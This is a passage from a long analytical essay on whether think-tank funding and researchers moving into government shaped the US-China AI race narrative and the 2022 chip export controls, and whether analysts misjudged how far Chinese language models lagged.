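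Critics also see a commercial conflict of interest. Moskovitz invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic's chief executive later called for tighter export controls. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior Open Philanthropy official who handled the grants to CSET, sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from the investment into his philanthropy. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesperson, said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that it was "misguided" to think that money motivated the funders or their grantees.

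### Defence contractors and chip companies

Pentagon contractors gave more than $34.7 million to think tanks that work on defence policy from 2019 to 2023. The figure comes from the Quincy Institute, which campaigns for military restraint, and appears in Sludge's *This Testimony Is Sponsored by Lockheed Martin* (2025). It is a minimum, because 18 of the 50 think tanks that Quincy examined disclosed no donors. Open Philanthropy committed about three times the reported amount to CSET alone.

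The contractors' money matters more at general defence think tanks. CNAS and CSIS both publish their donors by donation range, and both lists include companies with opposing interests in China. CSIS lists its corporate donors in *Corporations* and its government donors in *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government*.

| Body and period | Defence contractors and governments | Technology companies with sales in China |
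|---|---|---|
| CNAS, October 2022 to September 2023 | Northrop Grumman and a US Air Force office, $500,000 or more each; Japan's embassy, $250,000–$499,999; Lockheed Martin, RTX and Taiwan's office in Washington, $100,000–$249,999 each | Qualcomm, $100,000–$249,999; Intel, $50,000–$99,999; Apple and Applied Materials, $25,000–$49,999 each |
| CSIS, undated lists | Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX, General Dynamics, General Atomics and the governments of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, $250,000 or more each | Qualcomm, $250,000 or more; ASML, $100,000–$249,999; Nvidia, $50,000–$99,999; Apple, $5,000–$49,999 |
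| CSET, 2025 | Leidos, $15,000–$99,999 | Apple, $15,000–$99,999; Nvidia, $1,000–$14,999 |

Eleven defence contractors gave CNAS at least $1 million between them, counting a gift from Neal Blue through General Atomics. Seven chip and electronics donors with business in China, including their trade association, gave at least $375,000. These totals use the bottom of each donation band, so the comparison is rough. CNAS had more funding to lose by offending the contractors, but it also risked losing funding if it offended the chip and electronics donors. Some donors also have mixed interests. Boeing, which gave to both CNAS and CSIS, sells warplanes to the Pentagon and airliners to Chinese airlines.

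CNAS and CSET are also financially linked. CSET gave CNAS between $250,000 and $499,999 in the same year, and Danzig, whose report influenced Open Philanthropy, was a small donor to both.

CNAS says it keeps sole editorial control over its work and takes no institutional positions. CSIS promises in *Financial Information* to disclose support for particular projects on the publications themselves. These policies make it harder to pay secretly for a conclusion, but they depend on the institutions policing themselves. Responsible Statecraft, Quincy's magazine, cites a $250,000 gift to CNAS in 2016 as an example of money from the United Arab Emirates that came with conditions.

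The closest thing to a paid conclusion about the AI race is the article in The Atlantic that Booz Allen sponsored with CSIS. The article was labeled as sponsored, so readers could see who had paid for it, unlike a research report with a hidden funder. The label doesn't make the article's comparison with the space race sound.

### Schmidt and his commission

Eric Schmidt, the NSCAI's chairman, funds SCSP. He also gave CSET between $100,000 and $999,999 in 2025, according to CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

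Transformer describes the NSCAI as "stacked with industry insiders". Its members recommended closer ties with commercial AI providers as well as the five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, so the industry stood to gain whether or not their warning about China was accurate. This conflict of interest is more serious than an ordinary donation to a think tank because the commission had a mandate from Congress. Matheny was also a commissioner while he ran CSET, so the head of one of the main research bodies had a say in the official verdict.

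In the commission's defence, Congress wanted advice on a technology that people in a few companies knew best. The commissioners also asked for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, which would reduce American toolmakers' sales, so they weren't simply seeking favours for the whole industry. But these points don't defend the recommendations on spending, which readers had good reason to check against evidence from people with nothing to sell.

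### Money with links to China

Among funders on the pro-engagement side, critics most often name the China-United States Exchange Foundation. Tung Chee-hwa, Hong Kong's first chief executive after British rule, founded it, and it has paid for exchanges and work at American institutions. Critics regard it as part of Beijing's effort to win influence abroad, while the foundation describes itself as independent and privately funded. Reporters have also described donations from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, to Brookings, which has a research independence policy. Either donor's payments would count as evidence about AI research only if they were linked to particular reports on Chinese AI and to conclusions the authors would not otherwise have reached.

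Brookings's more recent list of large donors names no Chinese companies. Brookings Institution's *Honor Roll* (2026), which covers July 2024 to June 2025, the year in which DeepSeek released R1, names 12 donors of $1 million or more and also lists anonymous donors. The named donors include Phil Knight, who co-founded Nike, and the foundation of the mining company BHP. Nike and BHP both sell a great deal to China. If sales in China make a donor suspect, nearly every large company is suspect, and so is nearly every think tank, including the hawkish ones.

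A narrower test is to look for research that went against a donor's interests. Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, has called export controls "misguided" and gave money to CSET in 2025. That year CSET analysed nearly 3,000 of the PLA's AI-related contract awards. CSET reports that the study informed congressional oversight of advanced chip exports to China, scrutiny that Nvidia presumably did not want. The test is weak because Nvidia gave less than $15,000, but the result is the opposite of what we would expect if donors simply determined the conclusions.

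Unlike these bodies, Concordia AI works in Beijing, where offending the government could have worse consequences than losing a grant. Kwan Yee Ng, its head of international AI governance, told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Ng may be right, but a consultancy in Beijing would take a serious risk by publishing evidence of a secret state project to build AGI. Its agreement with the sceptics is therefore weaker evidence than the same view from a body that was free to disagree.

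### The Horizon fellowships

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work inside government. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 US law allows nonprofits to pay such fellows' salaries. By October 2023, when Politico published its investigation, Horizon fellows were working for three senators who led the Senate's work on AI legislation, in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, and at CSET and RAND.

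Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He thought fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, and Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said that Open Philanthropy played no active role in choosing, training or placing them.

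Politico found one document that complicates this defence, an Open Philanthropy text from August 2022. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it welcomed ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. The language later disappeared from Horizon's site. The document suggests that the fellowship at first selected candidates partly for their interests, though not for their conclusions.

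None of this shows that the fellows inflated the China threat. The critics Politico cited worried instead that the network would draw Congress towards speculative catastrophes and licensing rules that might protect large AI companies. Zwetsloot had written an essay with Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding, *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, that argued against zero-sum thinking about America and China. Open Philanthropy's choice of him suggests that it was not recruiting China hawks to run its programmes.

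Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised Horizon fellowships for 2027, still with federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a sympathetic account from another funder, every fellow who had finished by the time it was written had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon's long-term effect may therefore depend more on whom it brings to Washington than on what they write during the fellowship.

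### Same funder, different conclusions

When Open Philanthropy launched CSET in 2019, it described a founding team that included Toner and William Hannas. Toner had been a senior research analyst at the foundation and had then studied Chinese AI while living in Beijing. Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's open-source branch. Although they worked for the same employer and, for most of that time, had the same main funder, Toner went on to doubt Chinese prowess in AI, while Hannas warns that China is working towards AGI by several routes.

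The case of Toner and Hannas is strong evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy paid for a single view of China. It is weaker evidence against subtler influence, partly because their views don't flatly contradict each other. Toner doubted China's capability, while Hannas warns largely about its ambition, so both could be right. Open Philanthropy may also have picked both because they took advanced AI seriously, which many China specialists in 2019 did not.

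Toner became CSET's interim executive director in September 2025. Her first annual report credits Hannas's team with "raising the banner" about China's aggressive pursuit of AGI. If she had wanted the centre to adopt her views, the report would probably have described that work less favourably.

Transformer's critique of the race narrative discloses that Open Philanthropy, under its new name, is the publication's primary funder and also funds the journalism centre where the article's author works. The article nevertheless names CSET and RAND, both funded by Open Philanthropy, among the bodies that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race. The same foundation has therefore funded both the research and a leading critique of it. But the article's main complaint is that companies use China to escape regulation, a complaint that a foundation worried about AI risk has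 good reason to welcome. The funding predicts Transformer's concern with AI safety quite well, but not its position on China.

An institution's donor list also can't explain why Kania and Allen, who both wrote for CNAS, stressed different things. Grants for particular people's work might explain such differences. In 2020, Open Philanthropy made a grant for Paul Scharre's work at CNAS, and he later argued for licensing advanced AI. He may already have held that view, in which case the grant helped him pursue it but didn't cause it.

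The documented cases in AI research look much more like funders choosing people than funders paying for conclusions. There is also good evidence that money shapes which questions researchers study. Open Philanthropy set up CSET to work on security and emerging technology, and one of the centre's original goals was to assess developments in "countries of interest to U.S. policy communities". CSET's staff say they set their agenda partly from questions policymakers send them. Because policymakers in Washington ask about China, the centre studies it, and it plans to do more of this work in 2026.

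Such an agenda can mislead even if every report is accurate. Officials who read 50 careful papers on Chinese AI and two on accidents in American laboratories may overrate the first danger and underrate the second. The fault is in the choice of topics, so a critic has to show it by comparing what an organization studied with what it could have studied. CSET also publishes on biotechnology, the workforce and the harms of AI, so its imbalance is smaller than the one in this example.

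### Jobs, clearances and visas

Researchers respond to career incentives as well as grants. One of CSET's founding goals was to prepare its people for important policy roles, and several of them went on to work in the White House under President Biden. Researchers who want such jobs have a reason to avoid sounding naive about China. Applicants for an American security clearance must also report foreign contacts and travel, so years spent in China may hinder a scholar's career in government even if they help the scholar's research.

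This doesn't always push people towards alarm. The Trump administration has been more willing than its predecessor to allow chip sales to China, so someone who chose their opinions to get a job would have needed different ones in 2023 and 2025.

Attention is a steadier reward than money. CSET's annual report highlights that its study of PLA contracts was an exclusive in The Wall Street Journal and that the chairman of the House China committee spoke at a conference based partly on it. The study deserved attention because contracts are good evidence, but an equally careful report that the PLA had bought little of interest would probably have received less.

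Researchers on the engagement side depend on visas the way others depend on security clearances. Allen's report drew on visits and private conversations, and a researcher whom Beijing keeps out can't repeat that work. In March 2021, after the European Union sanctioned Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang, China sanctioned MERICS, a Berlin think tank that specialises in China. Scholars who depend on interviews have more to lose from such sanctions than those who read procurement records in Washington.

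If people who visit China sound calmer, it is hard to tell whether they learned something there or want to be allowed back. Allen, at least, did not write like someone protecting his access, since he was as blunt about China's military ambitions as about its officials' fears.

### What a proper test would need

A study that could separate these explanations would need at least four things:

1. It would include every report on Chinese AI from a fixed set of bodies over several years. The famous reports are a poor sample, because alarming and contrarian work is more likely to become famous.
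2. Readers who know the Chinese sources would rate each capability claim and each ambition claim against the evidence of the time. They would do this without seeing the author, the institution or the donors.
3. The researchers would match each report to the money behind that project in that year. Annual lists in broad bands are too crude for this, and some bodies publish no list.
4. They would follow individual authors before and after a change of funder. If an author was equally alarmed both times, the funder probably selected that author. If the author's ratings moved with the money, influence becomes much more likely.

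Nobody appears to have tested whether funding predicts conclusions. Quincy has counted donations, which doesn't show whether the research was accurate, and He and Heeks have sorted claims about an AI cold war, which doesn't show who paid for them. Critics usually find a report they dislike and then look up its donors. Because most large think tanks have both defence and technology donors, the critics will nearly always find one to object to.

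Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the top band of CSET's cumulative list, at $10 million or more, but it is missing from the list of 2025 donors. The largest donors that year were Craig Falls and Google's charitable arm, at $1 million or more each. Hannas's team at CSET kept warning about Chinese AGI work in 2025, which suggests that its conclusions did not depend on new gifts from Open Philanthropy. However, CSET had expected its earlier funding to last until 2025, so the old grants may still have been paying salaries. CSET's reports from 2026 onwards will be a better test of whether its view of China changes with its donors.

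## How did the research reach officials, and did it change what they and the public believed?

Research on Chinese AI reached the White House mainly because researchers took jobs there. In 2021 several people from CSET and the NSCAI joined the Biden administration and began working on ways to cut off China's supply of advanced chips. The fullest accounts are The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, and the Carnegie Endowment's history of Biden's China policy (2026), which also uses interviews.

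| Person | Before joining | Role under Biden |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director of CSET; member of the NSCAI | Senior posts at the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET | Senior director for technology and national security at the NSC |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET | Several White House posts, including special adviser on AI |
| Saif Khan | CSET | White House staff |
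| Chris McGuire | Research director of the NSCAI | NSC technology team |

Matheny held three posts at once, according to The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech National Security and China* (2024). WIRED, as summarised by Transformer, traced the key work on export controls to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office.

By itself, this shows only that some people changed jobs. An administration that already wanted chip controls could have hired them because they agreed with it. To show that their research had influence, we need evidence that it changed what officials believed or did.

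### What the researchers brought with them

The researchers did not invent the idea of denying chips to China. In 2019 the first Trump administration barred American companies from selling to Huawei without a licence. The ban hurt Huawei much less than officials had promised, because companies said that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration stopped the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from supplying Huawei by using the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made anywhere with American technology. The administration also put China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, on a trade blacklist and pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

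McGuire told The Wire China that he and his colleagues at the NSCAI had noticed a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, and that "the Trump administration demonstrated we had the regulatory tools" to use it. So the US government had the tools and was willing to use them against China before the researchers arrived.

The researchers added a reason to aim the controls at AI. In the summer of 2020 Buchanan argued in the magazine Foreign Affairs that Washington should worry less about data and more about computing power. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, he recalls that two things had convinced him. One was a paper on "scaling laws" by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic, which described mathematically how AI models improve as developers use more computing power. The other was the release of GPT-3 in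 May 2020, which suggested that large investments in computing would pay off.

The evidence that most influenced Buchanan was about AI in general and came from an American AI laboratory. China-focused research supplied the other half of the case for controls, which was that China could not easily make the chips itself. According to the Carnegie Endowment, work by CSET and the NSCAI found that this would be very hard because China lacked the expertise to build chipmaking equipment, which depended on American technology. Exaggerating China's chipmaking abilities would have weakened the case, since controls do little harm to a country that can easily replace what it loses.

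### From the transition to October 2022

Biden's incoming team had instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the presidential transition, according to The Wire China. The NSCAI published its final report in March 2021, after Biden took office, so the report could not have prompted those instructions. The commission's earlier work may have mattered, and so may McGuire.

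Lis Siegel, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that Eric Schmidt essentially suggested creating the commission himself while he sat on a Pentagon advisory board, and that Defense Secretary James Mattis then wrote a letter supporting it. She thinks its final report helped spread the language of competition among policymakers and weakened a rival movement for AI ethics. The commission's origins strongly support critics who distrust it. The claim about language is harder to establish because Americans were already talking about an AI arms race in 2018. Siegel herself calls the picture messy and doubts that the race narrative depended on one or two people.

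In the summer of 2021, the NSC's technology staff set out its approach in a strategy paper, which the council's most senior committee approved. The staff had an initial plan for the controls by late 2021, but disagreement over how far to go delayed them for most of a year. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department were on one side, and the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the trade representative's office were on the other. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, thought it better to keep China dependent on American technology. Treasury officials expected China to catch up anyway, and feared that a ban would push it to build its own chip industry.

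By early 2022 Biden had sided with the NSC. Former officials recall that he told his staff to "use a scalpel" on chips but to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition generally. The controls, issued on 7 October, restricted sales to China of high-performance chips and the equipment for making them, and required officials to refuse licences by default. The administration also used the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign companies from selling AI chips to China.

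Officials give two reasons for the timing. Nvidia was about to begin full production of its most powerful chip, the H100, and they wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Then Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August, and China responded with missiles and large military exercises. One official told the Carnegie Endowment that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". But the plan was months old by then and the president had already approved it, so the visit can explain the plan's timing better than its content.

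### How much was influence?

The best evidence that the researchers influenced policy is that few people in 2021 thought computing power was decisive, and several of those who did were working on the NSC's plan. If every expert in Washington had agreed, it would be impossible to tell who had persuaded the White House. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* pointed out that the controls came a month before ChatGPT, when people inside the AI laboratories believed in scaling laws but many outsiders did not.

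Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also seems to have changed the goal of the policy. America had aimed to stay a couple of generations of chips ahead of China, but in September 2022 Sullivan said that this was no longer enough and that America "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Chhabra defends the change in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He says that the West did not promise the Soviet Union technology two generations old, and that the idea became popular only after the Soviet collapse left America without a major enemy. Officials also thought that a fixed lead had become less useful because China could soon match the power of advanced chips by combining large numbers of older ones.

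Both supporters and critics of the export controls say that former CSET officials shaped them. Buchanan and Chhabra, who took part, have an obvious reason to claim credit. Buchanan says that he is proud of the policy, and Chhabra now works for Anthropic, which favours strict controls. But the Cairo Review, which calls the policy misguided, also says that former CSET officials drove the work on export controls and "heavily influenced Sullivan's thinking". Gregory Allen, who is now at CSIS, named CSET and the NSCAI as the two most influential institutions outside government.

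*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, offers a different explanation, which starts in the 1990s. It argues that American policy used to depend on distinguishing civilian buyers in China from military ones. Washington approved exports for civilian use and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. As the Chinese state took more control of private companies and tied civilian industry to the armed forces, that distinction became harder to draw. Officials therefore moved from restricting particular buyers to restricting the whole country.

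Kot warns that a single case can't prove a general theory. His account explains why officials in both parties were willing to listen, and why they wanted controls on the whole country. It doesn't explain why the controls focused on computing power for AI, or why they came before most politicians had taken an interest in large language models. It's plausible that Washington would have tightened controls on chip exports to China in some form without CSET, but later and with less attention to AI.

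The researchers didn't get everything they wanted, either. Buchanan wanted "to do even more, even faster", and says that in hindsight he would have acted earlier to restrict high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. He remembers a colleague telling him in a meeting that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory, but the government was dealing with practice.

### The reason officials gave

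The public explanation in 2022 was mostly about weapons. The Commerce Department said the Chinese military used supercomputers to improve calculations for nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other arms. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Yellen insisted the aim was to limit China's military, not its economy.

Chhabra described the motives differently three years later. He told ChinaTalk that a "big focus" had been where language models were heading, but that weapons modelling was the easiest thing for people to understand at the time. He added that chips were used for weapons modelling, though "not at the scale that would really be impacted by export controls". The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, guessed that at most about 2% of the chips went directly to such work.

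Buchanan says that everything in the official justification was true, and that the controls made sense whether or not AGI was coming. But a true statement about a minor use can still mislead people about why a policy exists. Officials had serious grounds for worrying about military AI in general, since the Pentagon thought the PLA was catching up, but they gave the public a simpler reason than the one several of them found most important.

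It is less clear how many officials were already thinking about AGI. Transformer says that concern about AGI partly drove the controls and grew after ChatGPT's release. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Biden officials saw restrictions as essential to winning a race to AGI, but it interviewed people after ChatGPT had made AGI an everyday subject in Washington. Former officials may describe their thinking in 2022 in words they picked up later. A memo from 2021 would be better evidence than an interview from 2025, but the strategy paper was internal.

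### What Biden's officials believed by January 2025

As Biden left office, Axios reporters published an account of what his senior staff thought about AI. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they wrote that "every background conversation we had with President Biden's high command came back to China". They also said that officials calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead.

Axios's reporting is good evidence of what top officials thought in January 2025 but poor evidence of what they thought in 2021, and its word "every" can't be true of the whole administration. A month earlier, Raimondo had said that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand". The Treasury's doubts about the controls were also doubts about the race, because officials who expected China to catch up anyway saw less value in slowing it down. Axios's sources spoke on background, so readers can't tell how many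 came from the NSC, where the strongest supporters of the controls worked.

Some observers tried to infer officials' beliefs from their policies. When the administration issued its last and widest rules on chip exports that month, Allen told Axios that they were a "break in case of emergency" policy, and that officials had decided the emergency was AGI arriving within a few years. Allen knows the field well and may be right, but a belief inferred from a policy isn't independent evidence of why officials chose that policy.

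Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (June 2025) described the need to keep an AI lead over China as one of the few beliefs that Biden and Trump shared, along with "virtually every person studying the geopolitical chessboard". This is fair about the two presidents but exaggerates the agreement among experts, since Jeffrey Ding, Matt Sheehan and Samm Sacks all study this competition for a living and have questioned the usual account of it. Trump's willingness to sell more chips to China also shows that the shared belief does little to determine policy.

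### The "Manhattan Project-like program"

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission used the race narrative more bluntly than Biden's officials had. The top recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report had 344 endnotes, and Lovely went through it the day it came out, hoping to find the best available evidence that China was trying to build AGI.

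Lovely found mainly summaries in the report of China's wish to lead the world in AI and to protect its industry from American restrictions, with hardly any analysis of what Beijing intended to do with AI. Reuters nevertheless printed Jacob Helberg's unsupported claim that China was racing toward AGI, and did not challenge it. Lovely expected far more people to read the Reuters story, which was about 300 words long, than the report. He asked Helberg for comment and got no reply.

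Lovely also cited China's 2017 plan, which set a target for an AI industry worth one trillion yuan by 2030, or about $190 billion in current dollars by his estimate. A commercial forecast put the Chinese AI market at $155 billion in 2030 and the American one at $224 billion. He concluded that Beijing was hoping for ordinary industrial growth rather than AGI, which some forecasters think would more than double income per person in a year. That is a reasonable reading of the plan, but a sales target from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted by late 2024, and a government could pursue AGI without putting it in an economic target.

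He then listed technical errors. The commission's staff referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described the company OpenAI as "a closed model". Their definition of AGI covered systems "as good as or better than" people but then required them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so Congress could not tell from it when the programme would have succeeded. These mistakes suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge had checked the passage, though they don't show that the commission was wrong about China.

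The commission could have defended its recommendation without any claim about Chinese plans. If AGI would bring a large military advantage, America might want it first whether or not anyone else was trying to build it. But Helberg justified the programme by saying that China was racing to build AGI, and that claim needed evidence. Judged by what the commission published, it was threat inflation, and better evidence from elsewhere would not make up for the lack of it in the report.

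Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied on LessWrong, and Lovely added the comment to his article. The reply was mostly an extension of Lovely's case. Gwern first passed on the impressions of Steve Hsu, a long-time China hawk who had been meeting investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing:

- Chinese science rewarded safe, easily cited work and discouraged daring leaps, but it was excellent at following up once the government set a clear goal.
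- Nobody was interested in an AI arms race, partly because people were confident that China could catch up within a few years of any breakthrough.
- Nobody would spend a billion dollars on training a single model without open support from the very top.

Hsu's report is more credible because it went against his years of predictions that China would overtake the West. But it was one traveller's summary of private conversations, and Gwern was relaying it second-hand. It also describes the Chinese state better than it describes DeepSeek, which had openly pursued AGI.

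Gwern's own argument was about what would happen after an American victory. In his scenario, the United States reaches AGI a year before China, and Xi Jinping realises his mistake, declares a national emergency and starts a race that had not existed before. Gwern considered several ways Washington could use its one-year lead, including hacking Chinese AI projects to sabotage them, asking the United Nations to ban rivals, selling China a licence and just enjoying faster economic growth. None of them looked both effective and acceptable. He compared this with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders kept going after they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious rival bomb project, and who had no plan for the arms race that followed.

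This is a stronger objection than Lovely's, because it applies even if the hawks are right that America can win. One possible answer is the "entente" of democracies that Amodei had proposed a month earlier. It would scale up AI quickly, restrict its rivals' access to chips, and then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they gave up the contest. According to Transformer, he credited the idea to a draft from RAND. Gwern would probably have doubted that Beijing would accept, but the proposal was at least a plan for using a lead, which the commission's recommendation lacked. Buchanan, who supports trying to stay ahead, concedes much of Gwern's point. He told ChinaTalk that more computing power only gains America time, and that "we get zero points" if America wastes it.

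Helberg later joined the Trump administration as an under secretary of state, but its 2025 AI Action Plan concentrated on spreading American technology rather than on his recommendation. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Chhabra and Buchanan had joined a government whose leaders were prepared to act on their ideas, but Trump's AI advisers disagreed with each other about AGI.

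### Studies of how people talk about the race

He and Heeks searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for the phrase "AI cold war", read the results, and dropped articles about business or other countries' rivalries. They added policy documents from government agencies, commissions and think tanks, but chose these by judgement because there were too many to search systematically. They then grouped the arguments by theme. Supporters of the phrase pointed to military investment and AI's many civilian and military uses. Critics said it exaggerated Chinese capability, served technology companies and contractors, and made conflict more likely.

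The review also describes a feedback loop in which American warnings make it easier for Beijing to present AI as a security matter, and China's response then gives Americans more reason to issue warnings. Jinghan Zeng, a scholar the review cites, argues that Beijing presents AI this way partly to get local governments, companies and the public to work on it.

Searching for one phrase may find too many critics, because people who object to the words "cold war" are likely to use them often. It can also miss people who hold the belief but describe it differently, as the NSCAI did. He and Heeks describe the arguments well, but their method can't measure how many people accepted them or when officials changed their minds.

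Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied what lawmakers heard directly from witnesses at six hearings on AI, which a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages of their testimony into themes. Three themes recurred: AI would bring enormous benefits, nobody could stop it, and American companies were building it in line with American values. She calls the third theme "AI nationalism".

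Leach cites Rijul Gupta, the head of a company that detects fake media, who cautioned senators against copying China's "state-driven approach" to regulation. She also cites William Dally of Nvidia, who spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead", and Senator Chris Coons, who worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of the Communist Party. Leach concludes that industry representatives linked American values to unrestricted AI, and that senators then adopted the idea.

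In Leach's own examples on China, the senator spoke before the industry witnesses. Coons spoke at the first hearing, while her witness list puts Dally at the third and Gupta at the fifth. He can't have learned his view from either of them there, although he may have heard something similar from companies in private. Leach doesn't count how often each theme appeared, so it's unclear whether China came up constantly or only occasionally. She also says that industry made up ten of 16 participants, which is hard to reconcile with 21 witnesses. The study shows that executives and senators used similar language about China, but not which group persuaded the other.

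Few of the witnesses specialised in China. One who did, Helen Toner of CSET, testified at the last hearing. In these hearings, senators heard about Chinese AI mostly from people who specialised in other subjects, though they could also have learned about it from staff, briefings or reports.

Kerry McInerney's work on "yellow techno-peril" covers how talk of an AI arms race can harm people of Chinese descent. As He and Heeks summarise it, she argues that such talk draws on an older racist picture of Asia as technologically advanced and threatening. She compares it with American fears of Japanese industry in the 1980s, when anti-Asian violence rose in the United States. The same review discusses the China Initiative, a federal campaign against economic espionage that critics accused of racial profiling. Scientists of Chinese descent, including AI researchers, described fear and anxiety that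 led them to consider leaving the United States or to stop applying for federal grants.

The fear among scientists is the better documented of these harms, and it works against even the hawks' aims, since they want America to keep its best researchers. Its cause is less certain, because investigations can frighten people whatever anyone writes about AI, and the campaign covered far more than AI. McInerney's comparison with Japan makes a link between rhetoric and hostility plausible, but it can't show how much hostility came from claims about AI and how much from the pandemic, the trade war or older prejudice.

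### What the public heard

The public could not have pushed the White House into the October 2022 controls, because officials developed them in relative secrecy to stop China learning how large they would be. Press coverage could still have changed public belief at the same time. Talk of a "new cold war arms race" over AI was already pervasive in the American media by mid-2018, according to a WIRED article that He and Heeks quote.

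Some of that coverage may have depended on the translation of a line in the 2017 plan. Chinese has no articles, Siegel told Computer Says Maybe, so the line could mean that China wanted to be *the* leading centre of AI or *a* leading centre. Translation is not her specialty, and she didn't insist on either reading. American commentators mostly chose the more alarming reading and called the plan a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Siegel described the plan as a "dreamy shopping list" from a country that saw itself as the underdog.

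Press coverage shows what people could have read, but not what they came to believe. To find out whether public opinion moved with official opinion, pollsters would have to ask the same question over several years, and the wording would matter a great deal. For example, people who say the government should keep safety rules even if they slow AI development are stating a priority. They might think Chinese AI is far behind, or think it is ahead and still want to keep the rules. To measure belief in the threat, pollsters would have to ask separately how good Chinese AI is, what Beijing wants from it and how much it would matter if China led.

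Congress offers indirect evidence of how well the China argument worked outside the NSC. The argument helped the White House win over some Republicans for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which put $52.7 billion into chip manufacturing and related programmes. Sacks's remark that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done fits that law much better than the rest of Biden's economic programme. Apart from the CHIPS Act, one senior White House official recalled, "the argument about China competition didn't tend to move people that much". The Carnegie Endowment found that some people in the administration and Congress were tempted to inflate the threat to justify bigger budgets, while others wanted to tone it down for the sake of diplomacy or trade.

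## Did analysts understate what Chinese developers could do?

In June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Jeffrey Ding, Jenny Xiao and Helen Toner argued in Foreign Affairs that Congress could regulate AI without handing the lead to China. Their essay, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, offers the clearest test of whether specialists understated what Chinese developers could do. They supported their argument with specific claims about Chinese large language models, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

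The essay's general conclusion, that China did not appear "poised to surge ahead", has held up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a capabilities index. Every model at the frontier of that index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. But the essay's claims about how far behind China was, and why, have held up less well.

### Four claims about Chinese language models

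Analysts' boldest claim was about how far China lagged. Ding, Xiao and Toner reported that Chinese researchers they had spoken with believed Chinese models were "at least two or three years behind" the best American ones, and later wrote themselves that China trailed by "years, not months". On Epoch's index, the frontier lag since 2023 has averaged seven months and never exceeded 14, so even an estimate of two years was at least ten months too long.

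Even if the claim meant only that Chinese developers would need two or three years to match GPT-4, it was still wrong. DeepSeek's R1 came out 22 months after GPT-4 and scored 139 on the index, compared with GPT-4's 126.

The estimate was not unusual at the time. *The Sino-American tech race*, an article written when GPT-4 was new, attributes the same figure to "those in the know". The essay's other evidence concerned the quality of Chinese models. Baidu had launched its Ernie Bot with prerecorded examples, and users found that it stumbled on basic maths. The Beijing Academy of AI's WuDao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters (the numbers inside a model that determine how it processes information) as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined several models, which inflated the count. This was good evidence that Chinese models were worse and that the press had oversold them. It was weak evidence of how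 many years behind they were, because in a fast-moving field a chatbot can be much worse than its rival and only a year behind. The attributed estimate was therefore a fair report of expert opinion, but "years, not months" was threat deflation, because it was more certain than the evidence allowed.

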